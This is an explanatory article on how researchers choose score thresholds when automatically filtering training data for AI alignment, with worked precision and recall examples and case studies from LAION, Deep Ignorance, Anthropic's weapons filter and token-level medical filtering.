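# How thresholds are chosen when training data is filtered automatically for AI alignment

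## What happens when a score becomes a keep-or-discard label?

Training data filtering is the removal of unwanted examples from a dataset before a machine learning model learns from it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained mostly on text, and their knowledge and tendencies depend heavily on that text. Developers who want a model without certain knowledge or habits can therefore remove some of the text before training. The datasets contain hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, so another model gives each example a score, such as an estimated probability that it is harmful or a rating of its quality. Someone then has to choose the threshold, which is the score that separates examples to keep from examples to discard.

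Filtering has become a tool of AI alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, partly because the alternatives are easy to undo. Later training can teach a model to refuse dangerous questions, but the model keeps the knowledge, and a modest amount of further training often makes it accessible again. Removing the dangerous material before training leaves less knowledge to recover.

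### The pipeline

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter that illustrates the usual order of work. They wanted to keep a language model from learning biology that could help someone build a weapon. They first defined the unwanted content, using 24,453 scientific papers as a proxy for dangerous knowledge and 66,360 papers on general biology as a contrast. They then checked each pretraining document against a list of 6,178 technical terms. Any document containing at least two of them went to a classifier (a model trained to sort text into categories), which gave it a probability of being unwanted. About 92% of the documents never reached the classifier. The team removed documents that scored above the threshold, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on what remained, and tested their knowledge. A model trained on filtered data is called the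 downstream model, and the filter is meant to change its behaviour.

The definition of the target content determines much of what is filtered out, before anyone chooses a threshold. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Its definition of "medical" includes anatomy, diagnoses and virology but excludes psychiatry, public health and childcare. If the classifier has learned that definition well, a page on epidemiology gets a low score and stays in the corpus at any sensible threshold.

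What gets discarded also depends on the unit of text being scored. O'Brien and colleagues split long documents into chunks and discarded the whole document if any chunk crossed the threshold, so long documents had more chances to be discarded than short ones. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, scored individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. Their filter can hide a medical sentence and keep the rest of the page.

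All of this concerns pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model reads general text. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, also filter at this stage, using a classifier that sorts web data into safe and unsafe. Developers also filter the much smaller datasets used in later stages. In fine-tuning, a model learns from examples of the behaviour its developers want. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. The scorer for these pairs is often a reward model, which rates how good an answer is, and the filter may use the margin, the gap between the two ratings. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports the results of running a reward model over open preference datasets. In most task categories, the model rated the answer marked as worse higher in a non-negligible share of pairs, which is partly why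 the paper recommends filtering by reward.

### Two thresholds on a million documents

Suppose a corpus holds 1,000,000 documents, of which 10,000 are harmful and 990,000 are acceptable. The base rate, or share of unwanted examples before filtering, is 1%. A classifier has scored each document, with higher scores for those more likely to be harmful, and a team is choosing between two thresholds.

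Threshold A is strict because it sits low on the scale. Its recall, the share of harmful documents that the filter removes, is 95%. Its false positive rate, the share of acceptable documents that the filter removes by mistake, is 5%. Threshold B is higher and more lenient, with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.5%.

| | Threshold A (strict) | Threshold B (lenient) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful documents removed | 9,500 | 8,000 |
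| Acceptable documents removed | 49,500 | 4,950 |
| All documents removed | 59,000 | 12,950 |
| Removal rate | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| Precision | 16% | 62% |
| F1 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Harmful documents left | 500 | 2,000 |

The removal rate is the share of all documents that the filter discards. Precision is the share of the discarded documents that really were harmful, and under threshold A it is dismal. A false positive rate of 5% sounds small, but it applies to 990,000 documents, and 5% of those is about five times the number of harmful documents in the whole corpus. F1 combines precision and recall in one number, their harmonic mean:

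F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Threshold B clearly has the highest F1 score, but that does not make it the right choice. Going from B to A removes another 1,500 harmful documents and also discards another 44,550 acceptable ones, about 30 for each harmful one. A team worried about weapons might accept that trade, while a team worried about rude language might not, and the F1 formula doesn't account for how serious the harm is.

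Precision also depends on the base rate. If threshold A and its error rates stay the same but 10% of the corpus is harmful, the filter removes 140,000 documents, of which 68% are harmful. With a base rate of 0.1%, it removes 50,900, of which fewer than 2% are harmful. Precision measured on a test set in which half the examples are harmful is therefore a poor guide to precision on a web corpus in which hardly any are, although a developer who knows both base rates can correct the scores for the difference.

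To measure any of these rates, a team needs a sample of examples labelled by people or by a model they trust. These labels also contain errors. Glarou and Jaggi had a language model label 50,000 documents by majority vote over five attempts. The model reached an F1 of 0.89 on 300 documents they had labelled by hand.

Glarou and Jaggi's medical classifier shows the same tradeoff on real text. When they selected the highest-scoring documents, up to 5% of the corpus's tokens, precision was 0.94, but the selection included only 51% of the medical documents. Selecting the top 20% of tokens raised recall to 99% and lowered precision to 0.45. The threshold with the best F1 lay between the two and would have left 15% of medical documents in the corpus. Glarou and Jaggi used both cuts. They removed the top 20% from the training text and used the top 5% as negative examples to train the model against,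 where a harmless document included by mistake would do active damage.

Precision can be much worse than that. *What Should We Remove?* (2026) reports on filtering data for a later training stage. The filter was meant to discard training problems that overlap with the benchmark questions used to test the model, based on a similarity score. At a threshold of 0.80, 52 of 59 sampled removals were mistakes. The researchers had set a target precision of 0.90 in advance, and no similarity threshold they tried reached it.

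### Absolute and relative thresholds

An absolute threshold discards everything above a fixed score, such as 0.5, while a relative threshold discards a fixed share of the data, such as the worst 5%. With one scorer and one corpus, either can be converted into the other. Glarou and Jaggi's top 5% of tokens, for example, corresponds to a score of 0.75. The two thresholds can give different results when the scorer or the data changes. If a new batch contains more harmful text, an absolute threshold removes more of it, while a relative threshold removes the same share as before and leaves the additional harmful text in. A 5% relative threshold also discards 5% of a batch that contains no harmful text.

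Changing the scorer is the bigger problem for absolute thresholds, because a score of 0.5 can mean different things for different models. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) ran classifiers and language models over 1.25 million news comments. Human raters had labeled 7.6% of the comments toxic. At a threshold of 0.5, one small classifier flagged 5.2% of them, while Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose language model, flagged 57.0%.

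A relative threshold fixes how much data is removed, but the scorer still determines which data that is. When Yue and Vance set each scorer to flag 7.6% of the comments, matching the human raters, recall still ranged from 0.18 to 0.73. This is partly because the scorer with the lowest recall was built to find hate speech, which is narrower than toxicity, and the one with the highest had trained partly on labels from the same collection of comments. Still, a team that reports only "we removed the worst 7.6%" could have recall as low as 0.18 or as high as 0.73.

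Thresholds in published filters vary just as widely. O'Brien and colleagues chose 0.0105 for their biology classifier. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) chose 0.939 to filter roughly similar material, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The second threshold is about ninety times the first, but that ratio does not measure how much stricter one filter was than the other.

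Some of this confusion would go away if every score were calibrated. A calibrated score matches observed frequency, so about 20% of the examples scored 0.2 are unwanted. Qwen's scores on the news comments cannot have been calibrated. If they had been, at least half of the 57% it flagged would have been toxic, several times more than the raters found in the whole collection. A calibrated scorer can still be useless as a filter, as a model would be if it gave every document in the million-document corpus a score of 0.01. A well-placed threshold also does not always stay well placed. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), a study of how models judge dangerous scenes in images, reports that a single threshold set without labels fails when the base rate changes.

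Many scores are not probabilities. Besides classifiers, Chen and colleagues tried scoring a document by how densely it mentions items on a list of hazardous names, and by how much better a model specialised in weapons text predicts it than an ordinary model does. Preference margins also lack a common scale. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) used five ranked answers per prompt and kept a prompt only if neighbouring answers differed by at least 0.5 in reward, which left 2,279 prompts. *DharmaOCR* (2026), on models that read text from images, required a gap of 200 between the two answers in a pair.

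### What the label throws away

After the threshold is applied, each example is labeled either keep or discard, and its score is no longer used. With a cutoff of 0.5, the filter removes documents scored 0.51 and 0.99 and keeps those scored 0.49 and 0.01, which then have equal weight in training.

In the million-document corpus, threshold A gives the same discard label to two groups with very different proportions of harmful documents. Of the 59,000 documents it discards, threshold B would also discard 12,950, and 62% of those are harmful. The other 46,050 have scores between the two thresholds, and only about 3% of them are harmful. A document's score shows which group it belongs to, but this information is lost when only the keep-or-discard label is kept.

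Medical statisticians have long criticized splitting continuous measurements into categories. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a guide for cancer researchers, warns that this discards information, that the loss is greatest with two categories, and that results can change with the cutpoint. *Individual participant data meta‐analysis to examine interactions* gives an example from a set of trials on weight gain in pregnancy, where dividing the women into two groups by body mass index was equivalent to discarding about a third of the data. The cancer guide does acknowledge that decisions need categories, and filtering is such a decision, since the standard pipeline either includes a document in the training run or leaves it out. Even so, as in medicine, it is hard to defend treating two cases on either side of a cutpoint as completely different when their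 measurements are nearly the same.

Labels near the threshold are also unreliable if the scorer is inconsistent. Yue and Vance had Claude Haiku 5.5 judge about 60,000 comments a second time with the same prompt, and 2.4% of its verdicts changed.

A keep-or-discard label on a preference pair doesn't record how much better the preferred answer was. Bai and colleagues (2022), quoted in the survey *Decoding Alignment* (2025), dropped the comparisons in which raters had expressed only the weakest preference and treated all the others as "binary and of equal weight". Such a rule can remove many pairs, because near-ties are common. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports that in two preference datasets, one of 61,000 pairs and one of 7,000, the answers in about half the pairs differ by less than 1.0 in rating. The paper argues that such pairs still carry information if the training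 method suits them.

### Which examples, how many, and what the model does

Moving a threshold changes both which examples are kept and how many, which makes results hard to interpret. If a model trained on strictly filtered data is worse at chemistry, the filter may have removed chemistry text in particular, or the model may simply have had less text to learn from.

Researchers can separate the two by holding the amount of data fixed. Chen and colleagues drew their filtered dataset from a larger pool, so that it had as many examples as the unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for slightly more than one pass through the data to reach the same number of tokens. In one version, they also replaced the discarded documents with others that had matched the keyword list but passed the classifier, which kept the share of scientific text roughly constant. *Alignment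 Pretraining* (2026), a study of how text about AI affects a model's own behaviour, replaced the 9.30% of pretraining data that its filter flagged with random draws from the remaining documents.

Counting the harmful documents that pass a filter is not enough to predict how a model trained on the remaining data will behave. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) examined filters for general text quality, including a well-known recipe that leaves only 2.1% of the original pool, and concluded that pretraining is "surprisingly resilient" to the sort of text such filters remove. If that resilience means a model can learn from very little text, it would be a problem for developers who want to remove specific knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi cite earlier work in which a model learned much of an unwanted subject from the few documents that passed the filter. On that evidence, a model might learn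 nearly as much from the 500 harmful documents left by threshold A as from the 2,000 left by threshold B, but the scores alone are not enough to determine whether it would.

A threshold sweep tests this directly by repeating the filtering, and ideally the training, at several thresholds. Rathi and Radford did both, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens and training a 521-million-parameter model at each setting. Repeating only the filtering takes little computation, because the scores already exist and the team only has to apply a new cutoff. Most of the expense is in training. For O'Brien and colleagues, building and running the most compute-intensive version of the filter took less than 1% of the computation of a single training run, and a $476,000 computing contract covered their pretraining runs together.

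## How do researchers pick the threshold?

Training a model at every candidate threshold would settle most disagreements about which one to use, but few teams can afford it. Most use cheaper methods, such as accepting a classifier's default cutoff or tuning a threshold on labelled data, and a single pipeline often combines several. Sometimes outsiders cannot tell which method a team used. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists sexual content and personal data among the material the model's developers filtered out, but it does not give a threshold or a method for choosing one.

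### Defaults

When a classifier outputs a probability, the natural default threshold is 0.5, because above it the unwanted label is more likely than not. Some classifiers come with a different recommended value. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of four pretraining filters, used the released default for the two that output continuous scores: the toxicity classifier for Dolma, an open training corpus, and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities.

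Using a default threshold makes sense in an audit, which should test filters the way people run them, but it is harder to justify when building a dataset. If the scores are calibrated, a cutoff of 0.5 minimises the total number of errors. That is the right goal only if losing a good document is as bad as keeping a harmful one, and few people who filter for weapons knowledge believe it is. Developers still use 0.5, for example to filter preference data for the Skywork reward models.

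### A fixed share of the data

A team can instead decide how much data to remove, as Glarou and Jaggi did with their cuts at 5% and 20% of tokens. This requires no labels, and the team knows in advance how much text will be left. But the team needs to know roughly how much unwanted text the corpus contains, unless a wrong estimate would do little harm.

The right share may also depend on how long the model will train. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal (2024) criticizes the usual practice of designing filters without considering the available computation. A long training run on a small, carefully filtered dataset repeats the same examples many times, and the model learns less from each repeat. Eventually, new examples of lower quality become more useful than repeated ones of high quality. This argument is about quality filters and only partly applies to safety filters. Discarding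 harmless documents hurts the model's performance more in a longer run, but a longer run doesn't make a document about weapons any more acceptable.

### Looking at examples: the LAION thresholds

The best-documented case of choosing a threshold by eye comes from LAION, a nonprofit that publishes open datasets. LAION collected images from the web and the short descriptions of them in each page's code, but many descriptions had little to do with their images. LAION therefore used CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns images and texts into vectors, to score each pair by the cosine similarity between its two vectors. A higher similarity means a better match, so this filter discards pairs *below* the threshold.

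The threshold for the first dataset, of 400 million pairs, was 0.3. *LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021) explains the choice in one sentence, saying that the value was "selected based on human inspections". According to a blog post, *LAION-400-Million Open Dataset* (Schuhmann, 2021), the team tried different values and had people judge how well the texts fitted the images. Values of 0.28 and 0.29 "also seemed okay in many cases", but after further inspection the team chose "the conservative value of 0.3".

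The next dataset, LAION-5B, was more than ten times larger, and its threshold for English pairs was 0.28. Beaumont's announcement, *LAION-5B* (2022), again credits human inspection, "of the test results". The full paper, *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022), gives no reason for the threshold, although it explains why the team kept using an older version of CLIP. Pairs in other languages needed only 0.26, but a separate multilingual model scored them, so that cutoff was not necessarily more lenient. Together the two thresholds removed about 90% of 50 billion pairs, leaving just under 6 billion.

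LAION explained how it chose 0.28 but not why it moved away from 0.3. Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) noticed this gap and guessed that LAION may have wanted to get the dataset past 5 billion pairs. A more mundane explanation fits the record equally well: the team had already found 0.28 acceptable in 2021 and used this more lenient value when it wanted a bigger dataset.

The lower CLIP threshold may have let more hateful text into the newer dataset. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) ran a hate-speech detector over text from both datasets. At a detector cutoff of 0.5, it flagged 0.298% of the texts in the older dataset and 0.344% in the English part of the newer one. The 0.5 cutoff is another default, but it doesn't affect which dataset looks worse, because the paper also plots the rate across cutoffs and the newer dataset has the higher rate at all of them. The paper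 lists the lower CLIP threshold as one possible cause, but its main hypothesis is that LAION had started collecting from worse parts of the web. LAION published the similarity score of every pair it kept, so dropping the newer pairs that scored below 0.3 and counting again could have helped show how much of the increase came from the threshold.

Looking at examples works best when the inspector sees both sides of the cutoff. Schuhmann reports that the team labelled 3,456 samples of the 400-million-pair dataset and found three bad captions, or 0.09%. That is good evidence about the pairs that passed, but it can't show how many good pairs the filter threw away. Researchers also use inspection at other points in a pipeline. Rathi and Radford, for example, set the cutoffs used to label tokens "mostly by inspection".

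Some teams look at a histogram of the scores rather than at examples, and put the threshold in the dip between two humps. This assumes that the wanted and unwanted examples form separate humps and that both are big enough to see. If only 1% of the documents in a corpus are harmful, their hump may be too small to see.

Scores sometimes fall into clear groups, though most classifier scores are much less tidy. In *K-Sort Eval*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) filtered human votes for a test of image and video generators, dropping those that strayed too far from the overall leaderboard. Each vote ranked the outputs of four models. They scored each vote against the leaderboard by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Swapping two neighbouring models gives 0.80, which they accepted, while a mix-up among three gives 0.40, which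 they did not. They set the threshold at 0.75. With four models and no ties, the correlation can only move in steps of 0.2, so any threshold between 0.6 and 0.8 would keep the same votes. Although the number was picked by hand, it is well justified because it follows from a stated decision about which mistakes to tolerate.

### The best F score on labelled data

With a labelled sample, a team can calculate precision and recall at every possible cutoff and take the one with the highest F1. Teams that care more about one kind of error can use a weighted version:

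F<sub>β</sub> = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

When β is 1, the F<sub>β</sub> score is the ordinary F1. Smaller values of β give more weight to precision, and larger values give more weight to recall. The *HAV classifier (modernbert-base)*, a small model that picks out social media posts worth an analyst's time, is an example from outside alignment. Its developers used validation data (labelled examples set aside for tuning) to choose the cutoff with the best F<sub>0.5</sub> that kept recall above 0.3. That cutoff was 0.909, with a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.50. In the model's documentation, they advise against defaulting to 0.5 because precision there is far lower.

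A filter for dangerous text would need the opposite weighting, and probably a heavy one. In the million-document corpus, the strict threshold A scores higher than the lenient threshold B only when β reaches about 5. The formula can't be used to determine whether 5 is the right value, so a team must still judge how bad each error is when it chooses β. The method also assumes that the labelled sample has roughly the same base rate as the corpus.

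### High recall on purpose

Some teams decide that missing an unwanted example is much worse than removing a harmless one, so they set the threshold low without calculating exactly how low it should be. OpenAI did this when it filtered the training images for DALL·E 2, its image generator. These teams assume that false positives do little damage, and it helps if they can explain why. LAION's filter for potentially illegal images removed many harmless ones, which Schuhmann considered acceptable because the web had a vast supply of other images.

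False positives also did little harm in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026). Its pipeline keeps harmful documents and adds reflections to them for the model to learn from. A harmless document flagged by mistake gets an unnecessary reflection, but a harmful document that the classifier misses gets no reflection at all. The developers therefore treated every document with a score of 3 or more as harmful, which covered 4.7% of the deduplicated documents.

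They then audited the flagged documents. Of 975 that the classifier had rated severe, 2.7% really were severe and 61% were benign. The mistakes included source code, safety data sheets and records of who owns a web domain. The same threshold in a pipeline that *deletes* flagged documents would have removed a lot of good text. A bigger problem is that the developers had chosen the threshold for its recall but had not measured recall. The audit sampled only documents scoring 3 or more, so it could not measure how many harmful ones scored lower.

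A filter with low precision can also have low recall. Schuhmann describes LAION's tagger for sexual images as conservative, meaning that it allowed more false positives in order to miss less. When the team checked the 3,456 labelled samples, the tagger had wrongly flagged 73 images and missed eight of the twelve it should have caught. Twelve images is a tiny sample, but the result doesn't support the claim that the tagger missed little.

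### Training at several thresholds

*DataComp* (2023), a benchmark for image-text datasets, justified its CLIP cutoff better than LAION had. Its creators trained models on many differently filtered versions of the same pool and chose the cutoff by how well the models performed. The other rules here are based only on the data, not on whether the filter achieves its purpose. DataComp's approach assumes that the tests measure what the team cares about, and that the best threshold for the experimental models is also the best one for the final model.

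Researchers can compare thresholds by training small models, if the results carry over to larger ones. *DataDecide* (2025) tested how well small models predict which dataset is best for a larger model, using 25 datasets and three random seeds. Ranking the datasets with 150-million-parameter models identified the better one for 1-billion-parameter models in about 80% of comparisons. Small models are probably a little less reliable for choosing a safety filter's threshold, because two neighbouring thresholds produce nearly the same dataset, while the 25 datasets differed in source and deduplication as well as filtering. Small models may also be too weak to show any dangerous knowledge. They could still help rule out a bad threshold.

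### A full example: Deep Ignorance

The biology filter that O'Brien and colleagues built for *Deep Ignorance* has several thresholds, which they chose in more than one way.

The first threshold determines which technical terms are on the keyword list. A language model extracted candidates from the papers used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and a term stayed on the list only if at least 40% of its occurrences came from those papers rather than from general biology. The team chose the 40% figure by grid search, trying a range of values and keeping the one that did best on validation data. On a labelled test set that included web pages, flagging documents that contained two or more listed terms caught 98% of the proxy documents, but only 44% of the flagged documents were proxy documents.

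The second threshold is 0.0105, and it applies to the scores of a classifier fine-tuned from a small language model called ModernBERT. The filter discards a whole document if any one of its chunks scores above the threshold, so long harmless documents can be much more likely to be discarded than short ones. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless chunks, independently of each other, the filter would discard 9.6% of harmless ten-chunk documents.

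O'Brien and colleagues write that they "settled on" a threshold of 0.0105, but they do not explain why they chose that exact value. It removed about 5% of the annealing data, the 50 billion tokens of higher-quality and specialised text used at the end of training. This looks like a target removal rate, but they do not say that they were aiming for 5%. They wanted to avoid missing proxy documents, even if that meant filtering too much. They acknowledge that more tuning might have improved the results, but they kept it to a minimum for fear of overfitting, which here would mean choosing settings that suit the test examples and work less well elsewhere.

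That explanation is only partly convincing. A team can overfit if it keeps retraining until a benchmark score looks good. But this team had already tuned the 40% figure on a validation set of about 30,000 labelled documents, and choosing one more number on the same set would have added little risk. A better reason for caution is that 36% of those documents were proxies for dangerous knowledge. The share in web text is far smaller, so the best cutoff on the validation set might have been a poor one for the corpus.

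The team trained its main models with two versions of the filter. The strong filter doesn't use the classifier and, throughout training, discards every document that the keyword list catches. The weak filter does the same for the first 500 billion tokens and uses the classifier only on the annealing data. The table gives each model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology that could be relevant to weapons. Guessing would score 25%. The last column excludes questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone.

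| | Pretraining documents removed | Annealing documents removed | WMDP-Bio, all questions | WMDP-Bio, without guessable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 0% | 52.79% | 43.20% |
| Strong filter | 8.42% | 9.36% | 39.91% | 34.68% |
| Weak filter | 8.42% | 4.96% | 41.16% | 33.87% |

Both filters work. In a summary of the project, O'Brien and colleagues write that they were surprised by how little general ability the models lost, and that they now think filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much.

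Comparing the two filters reveals almost nothing about the 0.0105 threshold, though. A threshold sweep would change only the threshold, but here one pipeline uses the classifier and the other doesn't, and the classifier is applied only to the last eleventh of the training text. The two models also read different amounts of harmless biology, because the team replaced text removed by the weak filter with documents the classifier had approved, which the strong filter does not allow. This difference remains even if the strong filter is treated as a classifier with a threshold of zero, since it discards everything the classifier would have reviewed. The results are also too close to rank, because the gap on the full test is about 16 questions out of roughly 1,270 and reverses when the guessable questions are removed.

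A better comparison comes from an "extra weak" model that the team released but left out of the paper's main experiments. For this model, they used the classifier throughout training and raised its threshold to 0.5, which removed 0.94% of pretraining documents and 2.02% of annealing documents. Its results appear in a model card, a page of documentation for a released model, in a revision by nielsr, a staff member at the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Averaged over two versions of WMDP-Bio, the unfiltered model scored 39.66%, the extra weak one 33.70%, and a model with the threshold at 0.0105 throughout training 30.50%. So the default threshold of 0.5 achieved about two thirds of the reduction that 0.0105 did, while removing about 1% of pretraining documents. The stricter model did no worse on general knowledge, with an average of 57.37% against 55.83%. This very small sweep, with two thresholds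 and one training run at each, supports the team's decision to go well below 0.5, but it cannot show whether 0.0105 was better than 0.05 or 0.001.

### When a rough rule is good enough

Researchers can reasonably skip a full sweep of thresholds when testing each one means retraining a model. Each of O'Brien and colleagues' training runs took about 15,600 GPU-hours, or five days on 128 high-end chips, which is too much to expect them to repeat for twenty thresholds. But that doesn't justify skipping checks that need no training. Lowering their threshold from 0.5 to 0.0105 discards another 2.9% of the annealing documents, or about 2.6 million. Someone who knows biology could read a few hundred of those, drawn at random, and get a decent estimate of how many were worth removing.

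A team without labels can sensibly start by looking at examples. The people who inspect the examples are producing labels, but these are lost if nobody records them. LAION's inspectors compared several cutoffs in 2021. If LAION had published how many bad matches they found at 0.28 and at 0.3, readers could easily have judged the later change in cutoff, whatever the motive for it.

A rough rule is also fine when the scores separate cleanly, as they did for the votes in *K-Sort Eval*. A team can test for this by moving the threshold a little and counting how many examples the filter treats differently. O'Brien and colleagues' scores probably did not separate cleanly, since 2.6 million documents fell between their two thresholds, although those thresholds are far apart. LAION's probably didn't either, given that its inspectors found matches at 0.28 acceptable "in many cases". Birhane and colleagues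 also point to research showing that cosine similarities from models like CLIP can be arbitrary. If LAION's are, inspecting the cutoff carefully would not fix the filter.

There is no good excuse for a poorly justified threshold when a missed example could do serious damage and nobody has sampled the documents that passed. The excuses are also weak when a team borrows a threshold from a different classifier or corpus, and they are weaker for a dataset that many people will use than for a single experiment. The developers of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, trained it on parts of LAION-5B, so they inherited its cutoff of 0.28. Because LAION published the scores, later users could apply a stricter cutoff, but they could not recover the roughly 44 billion image-text pairs that LAION had discarded.

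## How much does the threshold change a model trained from scratch?

Few developers have trained language models from scratch at several thresholds of a safety filter and published the results. O'Brien and colleagues compared only two thresholds. Chen and colleagues, at Anthropic, compared more for text about weapons, as did Rathi and Radford for medical text. Such comparisons are more common for quality filters, and they show how the best threshold changes with model size. However, quality filters are meant to keep the most useful text rather than remove a dangerous subject.

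### Anthropic's weapons filter

Chen and colleagues began with six ways of scoring a document. They fine-tuned a small language model on labelled examples. They gave a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two versions of written rules about what counts as harmful. They also trained FastText, a classifier that needs very little compute and learns from single words and pairs of words. The other two methods were the density of hazardous names and the comparison between a specialised model and an ordinary one.

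The team had no labelled documents for comparing these scorers, so it generated some. For the harmless documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. For the harmful ones, a version of the model that does not refuse requests answered questions from WMDP, the test of weapons-related knowledge. The prompted Sonnet classifier had the best F1 on these documents, at 0.96, and the small fine-tuned classifier came second with 0.94. Running Sonnet over a whole pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so the team built three filters around the fine-tuned classifier. One used it alone, one added the list of names, and one added the prompted classifier as a second step.

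The team then trained models in pairs, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data, and plotted each filter as a curve with one point per threshold. One axis shows how much weapons knowledge the filtered model kept, and the other shows how much it kept of some useful ability. For multiple-choice tests, the plots use a relative score that subtracts the 25% a model would get by guessing:

relative score = (accuracy with filter − 25%) / (accuracy without filter − 25%)

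At a threshold of 0.939, accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which gives

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model's lead over guessing was 33% smaller than the unfiltered model's, which is the 33% given in the summary of the results. Its accuracy was 2.9 percentage points lower, a drop of about 9% from the unfiltered model's accuracy.

Subtracting the guessing rate is reasonable, since a model with no knowledge would score about 25%. But the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing, so small errors in either accuracy have a large effect on the percentage. Chen and colleagues give each accuracy a margin of ±0.4 points. If the two errors are independent, the 33% has a margin of five or six points either way. The filter clearly reduced weapons knowledge, but by how much is much less certain, and 0.939 may look somewhat better than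 it is because the team selected it from a curve. By the same formula, O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed 46% of their model's lead over guessing, but they used different questions and their unfiltered model had far more knowledge.

Side effects were harder to measure. When the filter was too strict, it mainly damaged performance in chemistry and biology, the harmless subjects closest to the target. At a threshold of 0.939, the team found no significant drop in these subjects or in prose, code, mathematics or general knowledge. In mathematics, the filtered models did better than the unfiltered ones at some thresholds and worse at others. Noise explains this better than a real effect does, because a filter for weapons text has no obvious reason to affect mathematics, and if it did, the damage should grow as the threshold got stricter. A team that had trained at only one threshold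 could easily have concluded that the filter helped or hurt mathematics.

The filter that added the prompted classifier had the best F1, but it did not reduce weapons knowledge at all. The filtered models even did slightly better on the weapons questions than the unfiltered ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones, and that a prompt may not capture a definition of harm as well as labelled examples do. The first explanation is convincing, because an answer to an exam question is mostly about that question, while a web page may contain two hazardous paragraphs in the middle of something else. The other results were noisy, so the slight improvement probably doesn't mean that filtering taught the models anything about weapons.

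### Removing medical knowledge

Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They removed medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because they lacked the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. Except when testing the threshold itself, they used the value with the best F1 on held-out pages from the same collection, because they considered this the fairest way to balance precision and recall.

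That rule needs labelled tokens, and nobody had labelled medical tokens by hand. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the internal activity of a language model into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. One Claude model described each feature, and another sorted the descriptions into medical and non-medical. After the researchers dropped features with poorly fitting descriptions, 600 medical features remained. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features responded to it at least four standard deviations above their average. A token next to a medical one also counted if any medical feature responded to it at all, and the researchers repeated this step until the labels stopped changing. They did this to label whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter", rather than only the word "catheter".

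The researchers say they required two features because some features respond to general talk of health, so requiring only one would have marked a lot of biochemistry as medical. They chose the cutoff of four standard deviations by inspection. This choice matters because the classifier learned from the resulting labels, and its F1 score measures agreement with them. A looser rule would have marked more tokens as medical and could have moved the threshold that maximises F1. The optimised threshold therefore depends on one that the researchers set by hand.

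Another of their experiments suggests that the exact rule may not matter much. They trained classifiers on much cruder labels, giving each token the label that Claude Sonnet 4 had assigned to its whole sentence or document. Filters built on these classifiers were only slightly worse, although the gap grew with larger models.

#### Tokens against documents

Rathi and Radford tested both a token classifier and a document classifier in their sweep, removing from 3% to 50% of tokens. They measured each model's loss, which is high when a model predicts text badly. A good filter raises the loss on medical papers and keeps the loss on biology papers low. Across the sweep, token filtering gave a lower biology loss than document filtering for the same medical loss.

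Token filtering does better because medical text is spread thinly over the corpus. The document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but the feature-based labels marked only half of the tokens in those documents as medical. Only about 23% of all documents contained no medical tokens. A strict document threshold therefore discards a lot of harmless text, and a lenient one keeps many medical passages. The advantage of token filtering is one of the more trustworthy results here because it appears across the sweep, so a better document threshold would not have closed the gap.

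The size of the advantage depends heavily on the measure. At the F1-maximising threshold, the largest model trained with token removal had a medical loss that an unfiltered model could match with about 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. These differences are so large partly because it takes a large increase in computation to reduce loss moderately. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. When Claude judged their answers to ordinary health questions, token filtering cut the rate of correct answers by a factor of 10 according to the paper's main text, and by a factor of up to 20 according to a figure caption.

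#### Stricter thresholds and larger models

Rathi and Radford also trained models of several sizes at several thresholds. Stricter filtering improved the tradeoff between medical and non-medical loss as the models grew, but it also made them worse on both kinds of text.

Suppose a very strict filter removes 99% of medical tokens and half of everything else. A large model can learn most general subjects from the half that remains, but it has only 1% of the medical text. A small model learns less from each example, so losing half of the harmless text hurts it more. Rathi and Radford conclude that even a bad classifier can make a good filter if the threshold is strict enough and the model can grow without limit. The largest model in this test had 521 million parameters, so the claim about unlimited growth is an extrapolation. A developer with a fixed budget loses general performance straight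 away and may never train a model large enough for the better tradeoff to make up for the loss.

They tested the effect of bad labels more directly by flipping the classifier's decisions at random. Their best classifier disagreed with the feature-based labels on 11% of tokens. Flipping one decision in ten raises that to about 19%, rather than 21%, because some flips correct a mistake. Even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, but further increases had less and less effect.

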